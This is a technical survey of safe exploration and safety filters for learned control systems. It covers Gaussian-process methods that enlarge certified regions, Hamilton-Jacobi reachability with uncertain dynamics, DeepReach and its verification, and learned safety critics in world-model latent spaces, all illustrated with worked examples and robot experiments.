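A learned model is accurate only near its training data, so a controller that stays where the model is accurate never collects the data it would need to go further. Safe exploration methods get round this by extending the region they can certify a little at a time. They repeat a cycle:

1. Start in a small region where a known controller keeps the system safe.
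2. Among the states that the system can certainly reach and return from, choose one where the model is very uncertain.
3. Go there and measure how the system behaves.
4. Update the model and recompute the region.

The cycle ends when none of these states is uncertain enough to be worth a visit.

### Getting there and getting back

A boat with a top speed of 2 m/s explores downstream from a dock, with a weir far below. The current $s$ metres from the dock is $0.1s$ m/s, which the controller does not know. The boat can reach any point downstream, but it can only return from points less than 20 m away, where the current is slower than its top speed. Beyond 20 m, the current will eventually carry the boat over the weir, even if it has not hit anything yet.

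Suppose the current is known to be zero at the dock and to rise by at most 0.2 m/s per metre. It is then below 2 m/s for the first 10 m. If the boat goes that far and measures 1 m/s, the controller can certify a return from up to 15 m. The table shows how the certified distance grows under different assumptions, if every reading is exact.

| Round | Slope limit 0.2 | Slope limit 0.4 | Slope limit 0.2, readings uncertain by 0.1 m/s |
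|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 m | 5.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 2 | 15.0 m | 8.8 m | 14.5 m |
| 5 | 19.4 m | 15.3 m | 18.4 m |
| 10 | 19.98 m | 18.9 m | 18.98 m |

A looser slope limit slows the growth, but the region still approaches 20 m. If the readings are uncertain, the region stops growing at 19 m, because the controller has to allow for a current 0.1 m/s faster than measured.

The planning horizon can stop the growth even earlier. The boat needs 14 seconds to get back from 15 m and 30 seconds from 19 m, so a planner that allows 14 seconds for the return cannot certify anything beyond 15 m, even with a perfect model. Short horizons caused the same problem in SafeMPC's pendulum example.

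For some systems, no safe method can get close to the true limit. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum that can only rotate counter-clockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. Learning more about the obstacle would require moving the pendulum toward the edge of the arc known to be safe. Because the pendulum cannot turn back, a collision would be unavoidable by the time the obstacle was detected.

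### Enlarging a Lyapunov level set

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies the cycle to a controller's region of attraction. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), learned this region from experiments for a fixed controller. The 2017 paper also improves the controller during learning, which can enlarge the region itself.

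They assume a given Lyapunov function $V$ and look for the largest level set $\{V\le c\}$ in which $V$ falls at every step. The GP predicts the next state as $\mu$ with an error of at most $\beta\sigma$, so the next value of $V$ is at most $V(\mu)+L_V\beta\sigma$, where $L_V$ limits the slope of $V$. A computer can only check finitely many states, so the method uses a grid in which every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. At each grid point $x$ in the level set, it requires

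$$V(\mu)+L_V\,\beta\sigma < V(x)-L_\Delta\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V .$$

The Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit the slopes of the dynamics and the controller. Together they limit how much the change in $V$ can differ between a grid point and the states around it.

In the scalar example used for tubes, the system multiplies its state by 1.2, and the feedback $u=-0.7x$ reduces this factor to 0.5. With $V=|x|$, the formula gives $L_\Delta = 1.2\times1.7+1 = 3.04$, so the margin for a grid with $\tau=0.01$ is about 0.03. The decrease condition holds at $x=0.6$ if the error bound is below 0.27, and at $x=0.2$ if it is below 0.07. The condition fails within about 0.06 of the target, however accurate the model is, so the method has to assume that $V$ decreases in the initial safe region.

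The margin is also larger than necessary because the formula multiplies separate limits and doesn't account for the feedback counteracting the system's growth. The true slope of the change in $V$ is only 0.5 here. With that slope, the grid could be six times coarser along each axis. For a system with four state variables, the same ratio would mean over 1,300 times fewer grid points.

To collect data, the system can try actions that its controller would not choose, as long as the next state is certain to lie in the certified level set. Suppose this set is $|x|\le0.5$, the error bound is 0.05 and actions are limited to 0.5. At $x=0.4$ the controller would apply $-0.28$, but any action between $-0.5$ and $-0.03$ keeps the next state in the set. The algorithm picks the safe state-action pair for which the next value of $V$ is most uncertain. Since the system never leaves the certified set, the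 set can grow only if the GP's predictions are also accurate slightly outside it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after finitely many measurements, the method certifies at least as large a region as it could if the next value of $V$ were known to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ throughout the safe set. This may still be less than the true region of attraction, because the comparison assumes the same Lyapunov function and slope limits. For example, if the true region is long and thin and the level sets of $V$ are round, the certified region cannot cover it, however much data is collected.

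They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a weak motor. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, and its controller was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region was larger, a neural-network controller performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The final certified region lay inside the true stable region. However, the practical version set $\beta$ to 2 heuristically and gave up the exploration guarantee, because finding the controller with the largest certified region is intractable.

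### What "guaranteed" exploration means

SageMPC, the 2024 method of Prajapat and colleagues, assumes known dynamics but an unknown constraint, such as the location of obstacles around a robot. The constraint is described by a function $q$ that is non-negative at safe states, and a GP learns $q$ from noisy measurements of it along the robot's path. Every plan must keep the lower edge of the GP's band non-negative, end in a known safe set, and pass through a state where the band is at least $\varepsilon$ wide.

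When no such plan exists, the certified region contains every state that the robot could reach and return from while keeping $q\ge\varepsilon$. This is what "guaranteed" means here. Wherever the constraint stops the robot at the region's boundary, the lower bound of the band is zero. If the band is narrower than $\varepsilon$ there, the true $q$ must be below $\varepsilon$, so no path with $q\ge\varepsilon$ can cross the boundary at that point. The proof requires a system that can approach the boundary and turn back, which excludes the one-way pendulum but allows most cars, wheeled robots and drones.

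Exploration also ends in finite time. Each of the $n$ measurements comes from a state where the band is at least $\varepsilon$ wide, and there is a limit to how much uncertainty $n$ measurements can find:

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \le C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n, \qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\sigma_w^2)} .$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the largest amount of information that $n$ measurements could provide about $q$. For common kernels, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $n$, so the inequality fails once $n$ exceeds some $n^*$. If a plan lasts at most $T$ and moving between two states of the known safe set takes at most $T_c$, exploration ends within time $n^*(T+T_c)$.

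The bound can be very large: with $\sigma_w=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=20$, it allows about 55,000 measurements, and halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples this. It is mainly useful for showing that exploration ends. One of the paper's simulated cars got around a large obstacle with 146 measurements.

In simulations, a wheeled robot performed two tasks, exploring and getting as close as possible to a goal, four times each in ten random environments. All versions of the method stayed safe and completed both tasks. The robot was faster when it planned its next trip from the place of its last measurement instead of returning first, which the method allows as long as the robot is able to return. A simulated car could use any place where it could safely stop as its known safe set, so it could return by braking. The car's slowest plan took 259 ms to compute.

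These tests used a multiplier of about 1.7 instead of one calculated from a norm bound. Prajapat and colleagues also drew the constraint functions from a GP. These functions have no finite RKHS norm, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

### When the dynamics are unknown

When the dynamics are unknown, the controller can't be sure of reaching the state it is meant to measure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) solves this by requiring each plan to be safe under every plausible model, while the plan needs to reach an uncertain state under only one of them. If the system moves as that model predicts, it reaches the uncertain state and the controller takes a measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been wrong earlier in the trajectory, and the data from that part are informative.

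For this to work, the uncertainty at the planned state has to be larger than the uncertainty the system is meant to find. To be certain of a measurement with uncertainty $\varepsilon_c$, the plan has to aim for

$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w(\varepsilon_c+\bar w)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}) .$$

Here $L$ bounds the factor by which a deviation grows in one step, $L_w$ bounds the slope of the uncertainty, $\bar w$ bounds the noise, and $H$ is the number of steps. For $H=25$, $L_w=0.5$ and no noise, $\varepsilon_d$ is 13.5 times $\varepsilon_c$ if $L=1$, and 50 times if $L=1.1$. Since the bound on the number of rounds grows with $1/\varepsilon_c^2$, the system with $L=1.1$ may need about 14 times as many rounds to reach the same $\varepsilon_d$. Noise of at most 0.01 would add 0.49 to $\varepsilon_d$ in that system, and collecting more data would not remove this.

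The guarantee covers only the safe policies that the method can reach by gradually changing a policy it already knows to be safe. For example, if all the known routes pass an obstacle on the left, the guarantee may not cover a safe route on the right, because every gradual change from a left route to a right one goes through the obstacle.

Learning the dynamics everywhere would be wasteful if the system only has to perform one task. The paper's main algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the guaranteed reward of its best certified policy is close to the best reward possible under any plausible model. It also works in one continuous run, without resets. In tests on car racing and drone navigation, it quickly converged to near-optimal policies without compromising safety.

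### Learning from repeated trials

Some systems can return to a starting state by being reset after each trial. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, study systems with random disturbances, where the same control can succeed in one trial and fail in the next. They run each control several times to estimate the distribution of the state, the probability that it is safe, and the probability that the trial ends where a reset is possible. For instance, a chemical reactor may allow a reset only before an irreversible reaction begins.

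The method certifies a control up to a time $T$ if the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Suppose the required safety is 95%, the estimate is 97% and $\beta$ is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the lower bound is 93%, so the method rejects the control. Trials of similar controls may reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, which raises the lower bound to 95%, just enough for the control to pass. Exploration can start with a single safe control and extend to other controls and longer trials.

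The safety level in this method is the lowest probability of being safe at any single time step, so the requirement is a chance constraint on each step separately, not a joint constraint over all steps.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits only the expected total cost of each trial, which is weaker still. Its method, SBSRL, draws $M$ functions from a GP and requires the policy to meet a tightened cost limit under all of them. It also requires the total model uncertainty along the policy's trajectory to be high enough. This second requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) instead explores for a fixed number of trials before working on the task. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five exploration trials.

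The theory behind SBSRL is very demanding. As in the function-sampling method described earlier, at least one function has to match the real dynamics to within a tolerance, here $\zeta$. The cost limit then has to shrink by

$$\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

for $d_x$ state variables, $T$ steps and a maximum cost of $C_{\max}$ per step. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a reduction of 1 requires a tolerance of 0.000005. The experiments used 30 functions. For four state variables and 99% confidence, the formula for $M$ allows so few only if the norm bound $B$ is below 1, even with a very loose tolerance.

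In practice, 30 samples were enough. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout five training runs on a pendulum and five on a cart with a pole, while a version that checked only the GP's mean exceeded it on both systems. The theorem does not apply to these runs because SBSRL drew a new value from the GP at every step instead of following whole sampled functions. There were also no violations in a separate comparison that used whole functions drawn from the prior.

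For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replace the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks and give up the guarantee. They trained this version 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. It stayed within the cost limit throughout every run and earned higher rewards than the safe baselines. The comparison included SOOPER, a 2026 successor to ActSafe.

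The ensemble was also tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round a stack of tyres, with 60 control steps a second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. In three runs of 75 trials each, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

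### When an assumption fails

All of these methods need a safe starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing the first controller with a physical model, which is often accurate near the target. A car or wheeled robot can start by standing still. In the SBSRL experiment, a safe start for the real car required a lot of data, and the researchers first recorded 25,000 transitions with a policy that was already safe. If an engineer has neither a model nor a safe policy, none of the guarantees apply.

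The error bounds also have to hold throughout exploration. If a bound is too tight at one point, the method may add unsafe states to the region and then plan paths through them. Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend overestimating an unknown norm, although this slows exploration. An overestimate may even prevent exploration from starting, as it often did in the SafeOpt experiments described earlier. Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data, but this requires another assumption. The safety proofs of Berkenkamp and colleagues and of SageDynX also hold for models other than GPs, provided those models have an established error bound.

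The third assumption, that the dynamics do not change, is built into the way the region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect each new error band with the earlier ones so that a state and action certified as safe stay certified. SageMPC and SageDynX assume that each known safe set contains the last, and SBSRL clips its sampled functions to all the earlier bands. The certified region can shrink only when an update to Berkenkamp and colleagues' controller turns out badly, and they then return to the previous controller.

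Keeping the old bands is dangerous if the dynamics change. Suppose data from a car bound its braking deceleration between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², and wear then reduces it to 1.8. A GP trained on old and new data together might give a band from 1.85 to 1.95, and the intersection of the two bands is 1.9 to 1.95. At 1 m/s, the controller calculates that the car can stop within 0.264 m, but the car needs 0.278 m.

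A larger change is easier to detect. If the deceleration drops to 1.5 and recent data alone give a band from 1.4 to 1.6, the old and new bands don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. The engineer can then discard the old data and compute a smaller region. But by then, a car that was safe under the old model may already be too close to the wall to stop.

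## Reachability filters with uncertain dynamics

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts with all the states that satisfy the constraints and removes those from which the system cannot avoid a later violation, whereas safe exploration starts with a small safe region and enlarges it. The remaining states form the largest safe set, and the calculation also gives the action that keeps the system inside it. The calculation treats model error as a bounded disturbance and always assumes the worst case within those bounds.

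### A game between the controller and the disturbance

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin at state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for violations. Let $F(x,u,d)$ be the next state after action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The controller tries to keep the lowest margin along the trajectory as high as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as low as possible. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the lowest margin that results when both play optimally. It satisfies

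$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}(x)}V\big(F(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},$$

because the lowest margin occurs either now or later. A computer can solve this fixed-point equation by starting with $V=\ell$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $N$ rounds, $V$ accounts for every violation within the next $N$ steps. The starting point matters because, as Wabersich and colleagues point out for the continuous-time version, the equation can have several solutions. For example, any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it.

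The largest safe set consists of all states with $V\ge 0$. The action that attains the maximum keeps $V$ from falling, whatever the disturbance does within its limits. This is the emergency action. The simplest filter passes every proposed action while $V$ is positive and applies the emergency action when $V$ reaches zero. In continuous time, the equation becomes

$$0=\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}\nabla V(x)^\top\dot x\Big\}.$$

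Take a car at distance $p$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and brakes that provide up to 4 m/s². If model error can remove up to $\bar d$ of this deceleration, the solution is

$$V(p,v)=p-\frac{v^2}{2(4-\bar d)},$$

the distance left between the car and the wall once the car has stopped. Under full braking and the worst error, $V$ stays constant because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the car approaches the wall. The table shows the result at 2 m/s.

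| Deceleration that error can remove | Stopping distance | $V$ at 0.8 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0.67 m | 0.13 m |
| 2 m/s² | 1.00 m | −0.20 m |

If the engineer assumes the brakes lose at most 1 m/s² of deceleration but they actually lose 2 m/s², the filter does not brake until the car is 0.67 m from the wall. The car then hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

### Learning the disturbance and checking it in flight

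Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) use a GP to estimate the disturbance limits in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, which extends work they first published in 2014. At each state on a grid, the GP's 95% interval becomes the disturbance set $\mathcal{D}(x)$, and a solver uses these sets to compute $V$ and the emergency action. The system repeats the calculation as it collects data, so the safe set can grow or shrink.

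The 95% applies to each state separately, so the interval may well be wrong at some states. Fisac and colleagues prove that safety only requires the true disturbance to stay within the interval on one level set $V=\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between zero and the current value of $V$. Suppose ice covers the last 0.3 m before the wall in the braking example. The assumed limit of 1 m/s² is wrong on the ice, but a car that starts emergency braking at $V=0.3$ stops at the edge of the ice.

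This result leads to a run-time check in which the GP uses new measurements to update the probability that the old limits hold throughout at least one such level set. If the probability falls below a threshold, the emergency controller takes over even though $V$ is still positive. The check gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time but is hard to compute. The numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 states jointly, too few to represent a range of level sets well.

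The experiments therefore used a local check, which considers only the current state. Suppose the old GP predicted a disturbance of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², giving limits of ±0.98 m/s². If new data move the mean to 0.75 m/s² without changing the standard deviation, the probability that the limits hold drops from 95% to 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the emergency controller would take over. The local check guarantees only that $V$ does not fall at that moment, with at least the stated probability.

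Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors that were learning to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or the 2.8 m high ceiling. The safety model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed.

In the first test, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learning controller's parameters at zero, so it immediately fell. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² and applied full thrust in time to prevent a crash. After about 40 seconds the controller could make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target. The filter's frequent interventions slowed learning at first, because the data from those periods did not show the effects of the controller's own commands.

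The second test added GP updates and the local check. After ten seconds of flight, the GP had too little data, so its disturbance limits were too narrow and the resulting safe set was too large. The measured disturbances came close to the new limits, and the check repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from descending towards the floor. An update with 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

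In the third test, a fan near the floor created a disturbance that the model did not include. The quadrotor stayed away from the airflow when the check was on, but hit the ground several times when it was off. The fan's effect increased gradually towards the floor, so the quadrotor could measure it before it became dangerous. An abrupt change close to the floor would have left less time to react.

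### When the error depends on the action

Fisac and colleagues assume for simplicity that the disturbance does not depend on the action. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, drop this assumption. They train five neural networks that are linear in the action and write the model error as

$$d_1(x)+d_2(x)\,u .$$

Each entry of $d_1$ and $d_2$ can be up to three times the standard deviation of the networks' predictions.

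Suppose a single action between $-u_{\max}$ and $u_{\max}$ changes $V$ at a predicted rate of $b$ per unit of action, with an error of at most $e$. If $|b|$ is larger than $e$, the best choice is full force in the helpful direction, which raises $V$ at a rate of at least $(|b|-e)\,u_{\max}$. If $e$ is larger, the model does not determine which direction helps, so the best choice is no action, which also makes this part of the error zero. Modeling the error as a disturbance independent of the action would still lower $V$ at the rate $e\,u_{\max}$ in this case, making the safe set needlessly small.

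Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the safe set computed from the networks' average prediction alone included unsafe states. With the ensemble's error limits, the computed set lay entirely inside the true safe set. A third version used split conformal prediction with 95% coverage, whose error limits were the same at every state and so wide that the computed safe set was empty.

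The ensemble's limits are tighter because they vary with the state, but they have no coverage guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not reflect the actual errors. The researchers knew the pendulum's true equations, so they could confirm that three standard deviations were enough for that system.

They also tested a wheeled robot carrying a payload, which had to stay inside a rectangular area while moving at constant speed. They trained the ensemble on 120 recorded runs of about five seconds each. The emergency controller that ignored model error let the robot leave the area from both of its starting states, while the robust controller kept it inside from two nearby states. However, the first controller's starting states belonged only to the safe set computed without model error, so the test mainly shows that this set was too large. In a separate run, a filter based on a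 standard three-variable car model also let the robot leave, while the learned filter kept it inside from the same start.

### From grids to neural networks

The quadrotor and robot experiments both computed $V$ on a grid. With 101 points per axis, a grid over nine state variables would need about $10^{18}$ points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit for grids at about five state variables.

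DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that predicts $V$ from a state and a time. Training needs known values of $V$ only at the end of the time horizon, where $V=\ell$. At randomly chosen earlier times and states, the training loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the continuous-time equation. Training starts at the end of the horizon and gradually works backwards, so the known final values can spread to earlier times.

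The gradient of $V$ appears in the equation and also determines the emergency action. The network therefore uses sine activation functions, which represent gradients well. In a test with three state variables, replacing them with other common activation functions increased the mean squared error roughly tenfold.

That test was a pursuit game between two vehicles, where the pursuer acted as the disturbance. Training took 16 hours, and the network misclassified 0.43% of the states by volume. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same game with six state variables instead of three. Training took 17 hours, and the accuracy was about the same. This suggests the difficulty depends on how complicated $V$ is as well as on the number of variables, although the six-variable version has the same underlying solution.

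DeepReach took 20 hours to solve a game with nine state variables, in which one pursuer chases two evading vehicles. Earlier analyses treated each pair of vehicles separately and missed some unsafe states. DeepReach found starting positions from which the pursuer could force the two evaders to collide with each other. It took 25 hours to solve a problem with ten state variables, in which two cars have to pass a stranded vehicle.

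All these systems had known equations of motion. Other methods learn value functions from camera images, but DeepReach needs explicit dynamics. It also does not bound the error in $V$, so its safe set may contain unsafe states.

### Testing the learned value function

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the safe set after training. They look for a threshold $\delta$ above which the learned value can be trusted:

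1. Draw $N$ random states from those with a learned value above $\delta$. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate the network's emergency controller from each one.
3. If any simulation violates a constraint, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and repeat. If none does, stop.

Each round needs 75,683 simulations to show, with a confidence of $1-10^{-16}$, that at most 0.1% of the remaining set is unsafe. This number comes from a scenario bound with one decision variable. The procedure usually finished within three or four rounds.

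For three cars avoiding one another, a system with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. The failure rate in a million further simulations was 0.0005%. A single threshold can remove more of the safe set than necessary. When Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained a network, its worst errors occurred near one heading of the car, but the correction reduced the safe set at every heading. Grouping states by their predicted error and correcting each group separately increased the safe volume by 35%.

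The procedure is also sensitive to rare failures, because one bad sample can force a much higher threshold. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some simulations to fail. The scenario bound given earlier still applies, with its sum running up to the number of failures, and conformal prediction gives the same result. In one test, 731 of about 3.7 million simulations failed, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set is safe. For the three cars, accepting a safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999% increased the certified volume by 45%.

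If the network is poor, it may still be impossible to certify any part of the learned set as safe. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, no part of the set reached 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated outcomes and recovered a sizeable safe set.

These percentages apply to a state drawn at random from the whole set. A filter that hands over control only at the last moment does so at the edge of the set, where failures can be much more common than average. The simulations also used known dynamics without disturbances, so the test does not cover model error. Testing against worst-case disturbances is harder, because a disturbance derived from an inaccurate $V$ may not be the worst one. Lin and Bansal leave such testing to future work.

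### Intervening at the boundary or earlier

A filter that switches to the emergency action only at the boundary leaves the controller as much freedom as possible, but it can switch back and forth rapidly. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did this near the floor. Starting earlier makes the transition smoother. One way is to use $V$ as a control barrier function and require

$$\min_{d}\nabla V(x)^\top\dot x\ge-\alpha V(x).$$

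For the car at 2 m/s with an error of up to 1 m/s², this requires a braking command of at least $4-1.5\,\alpha V$. With $\alpha=10$, the filter starts braking gently 0.93 m from the wall. If the car is still travelling at 2 m/s, the filter requires 2 m/s² at 0.8 m and the full 4 m/s² at 0.67 m. A larger $\alpha$ moves the first intervention closer to the boundary. Unlike many barrier functions designed by hand, this one never requires more braking than the brakes can provide, because the calculation of $V$ includes their limit.

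Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on the pendulum from the opening section, using exact dynamics. Computing $V$ on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute. The resulting filter had a much larger safe set than the simple ellipse, so it intervened and chattered less, but it still switched abruptly. A hand-designed barrier function removed the chatter but had a smaller safe set. A predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps was smooth and had a large safe set, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

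When the model is uncertain, a larger correction can be better than the smallest one. Fisac and colleagues chose the emergency action over the closest action that keeps $V$ from falling because the emergency action gives the largest predicted increase in $V$. If the disturbance slightly exceeds its assumed limit, the closest action may let the system leave the safe set, while the emergency action may still be strong enough to keep it inside.

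## Learned safety critics and filters in the latent space of a world model

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability needs equations of motion and a formula for the constraint. For a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, an engineer has neither. The engineer has only camera images, the actions the robot took, and labels marking the images that show a failure. Reinforcement learning can estimate a safety value function from these data, but the estimate has no error bound.

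### Estimating the worst future margin

A safety critic $Q(x,a)$ estimates the lowest safety margin the system will meet if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas a safety critic keeps the minimum, so good behaviour later cannot make up for a violation. The critic is a neural network that should satisfy the discounted safety equation

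$$Q(x,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the current safety margin, $x'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Each observed step from $x$ to $x'$ gives a value for the right-hand side, and training moves $Q(x,a)$ towards it. The value function is $V(x)=\max_a Q(x,a)$.

The undiscounted equation, $\gamma=1$, can have several solutions. A smaller $\gamma$ guarantees exactly one but gives less weight to failures in the distant future. Suppose the margin is 1 in every state before a failure and $-1$ afterwards. If a failure is unavoidable and $n$ steps away, then $V=1-2\gamma^n$. For $\gamma=0.98$ this is negative only up to $n=34$, so a car that is certain to crash in 35 steps still counts as safe.

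The usual filter predicts the next state $x'$ under the proposed action and switches at a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } V(x')>\epsilon,\\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(x,a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If no prediction is available, the filter can check $Q(x,a_{\text{prop}})$ instead. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 lengthens the warning from 34 steps to 51. A positive threshold also compensates for some of the critic's errors. Researchers mostly choose the threshold by trial and error.

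### A critic that assists racing drivers

Switching at the last moment can startle a human driver. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, therefore use the critic as a control barrier function. Their filter applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$Q(x,a)\ge c\,V(x)$$

for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Like the barrier condition in Shield-MPPI, this limits how far the margin may fall in one step. The filter needs no dynamics model, because the critic already accounts for the action's effect.

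They tested it in a realistic racing simulator with 83 people, divided into three groups of similar skill. One group drove without a filter, one with a switching filter that took over at $V=0$, and one with the smoother filter. Both filters used the same critic. The smoother filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no filter, without reducing the drivers' comfort or sense of control. It also improved comfort, sense of control and satisfaction compared with the switching filter, and was at least as safe. The researchers had trained the critic on the same circuit, so the study does not show how well the filter would work with a changed car or track.

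Training took 12.8 million simulator steps and more than three weeks, and the researchers deliberately put the car in dangerous situations. A real robot cannot fail that often. One alternative is to learn a simulator from a limited set of recordings and train the critic inside it.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a world model as this simulator. A world model has an encoder, which compresses camera images into a vector called the latent state, and a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. They build the filter in four steps:

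1. Train the world model on recorded images and actions. The recordings must include some failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict.
2. Train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on images labelled safe or failed. The training loss pushes its output above a small positive number for safe images and below the corresponding negative number for failures.
3. Train the critic on rollouts of the world model, with $\ell(z)$ as the margin. Each rollout starts from a real encoded image. In the first experiment it lasted only 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.
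4. On the robot, encode the current image, predict the latent state after the proposed action, and apply the switching rule.

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The true value function was known, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the filter's classifications against it. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Starting from 250 truly safe states, its emergency controller avoided the obstacle from 240, compared with 246 when the critic was trained on the car's exact position and heading.

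In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28. The table shows the results of 50 runs. The risk critic, an earlier method, predicts the probability of a future violation instead of the worst margin.

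| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In the third experiment, a real robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one, and labelled the images by hand. The latent state consisted of 256 × 384 numbers from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection.

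When a person steering the arm pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the motion. It slowed sideways swings and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a controller to imitate lifts by the closed end, recorded with the bag sealed. This controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, but in only four with it, three of which lost a single Skittle. A controller trained on careful lifts performed equally well with and without the filter.

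The same filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the similarity between the bags but that the dynamics network could not predict how the stiffer ones would move.

### Four sources of error

The encoder, the dynamics network, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong. For the last three, the discounted equation shows how errors would combine if limits on them were known. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ limit the classifier's error and $\varepsilon_f$ the error in the predicted next latent state. Let $\varepsilon_Q$ limit how far the learned value function $\hat V$ is from satisfying the equation inside the world model, and let $L$ limit the slope of $\hat V$. Then

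$$|\hat V(z)-V(z)|\le\varepsilon_\ell+\frac{\varepsilon_Q+\gamma L\,\varepsilon_f}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma=0.98$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies errors by 50. A critic that violates the equation by 0.01 could therefore be wrong by 0.5, which is more than the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 that Nakamura and colleagues used on the arms.

The limits would have to hold at every latent state, and nobody knows how to establish them. A Gaussian-process bound relies on an assumed norm or slope, which an engineer can sometimes relate to physics. Training produces the latent coordinates, so a slope in them has no physical meaning. The classifier can be completely wrong about a kind of failure that nobody labelled, and training checks the critic only at sampled states.

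The formula leaves out the encoder's error and assumes that the latent state determines what happens next. Two bags that look the same from outside but have sweets in different positions inside may have the same latent state, and then no single value is right for both. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter lacks formal assurances and leave the combined effect of these errors to future work.

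A better failure classifier does not necessarily make the filter safer. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretrained vision networks as encoders. One version of DINOv2 produced some of the best failure classifiers but never the filter with the fewest violations.

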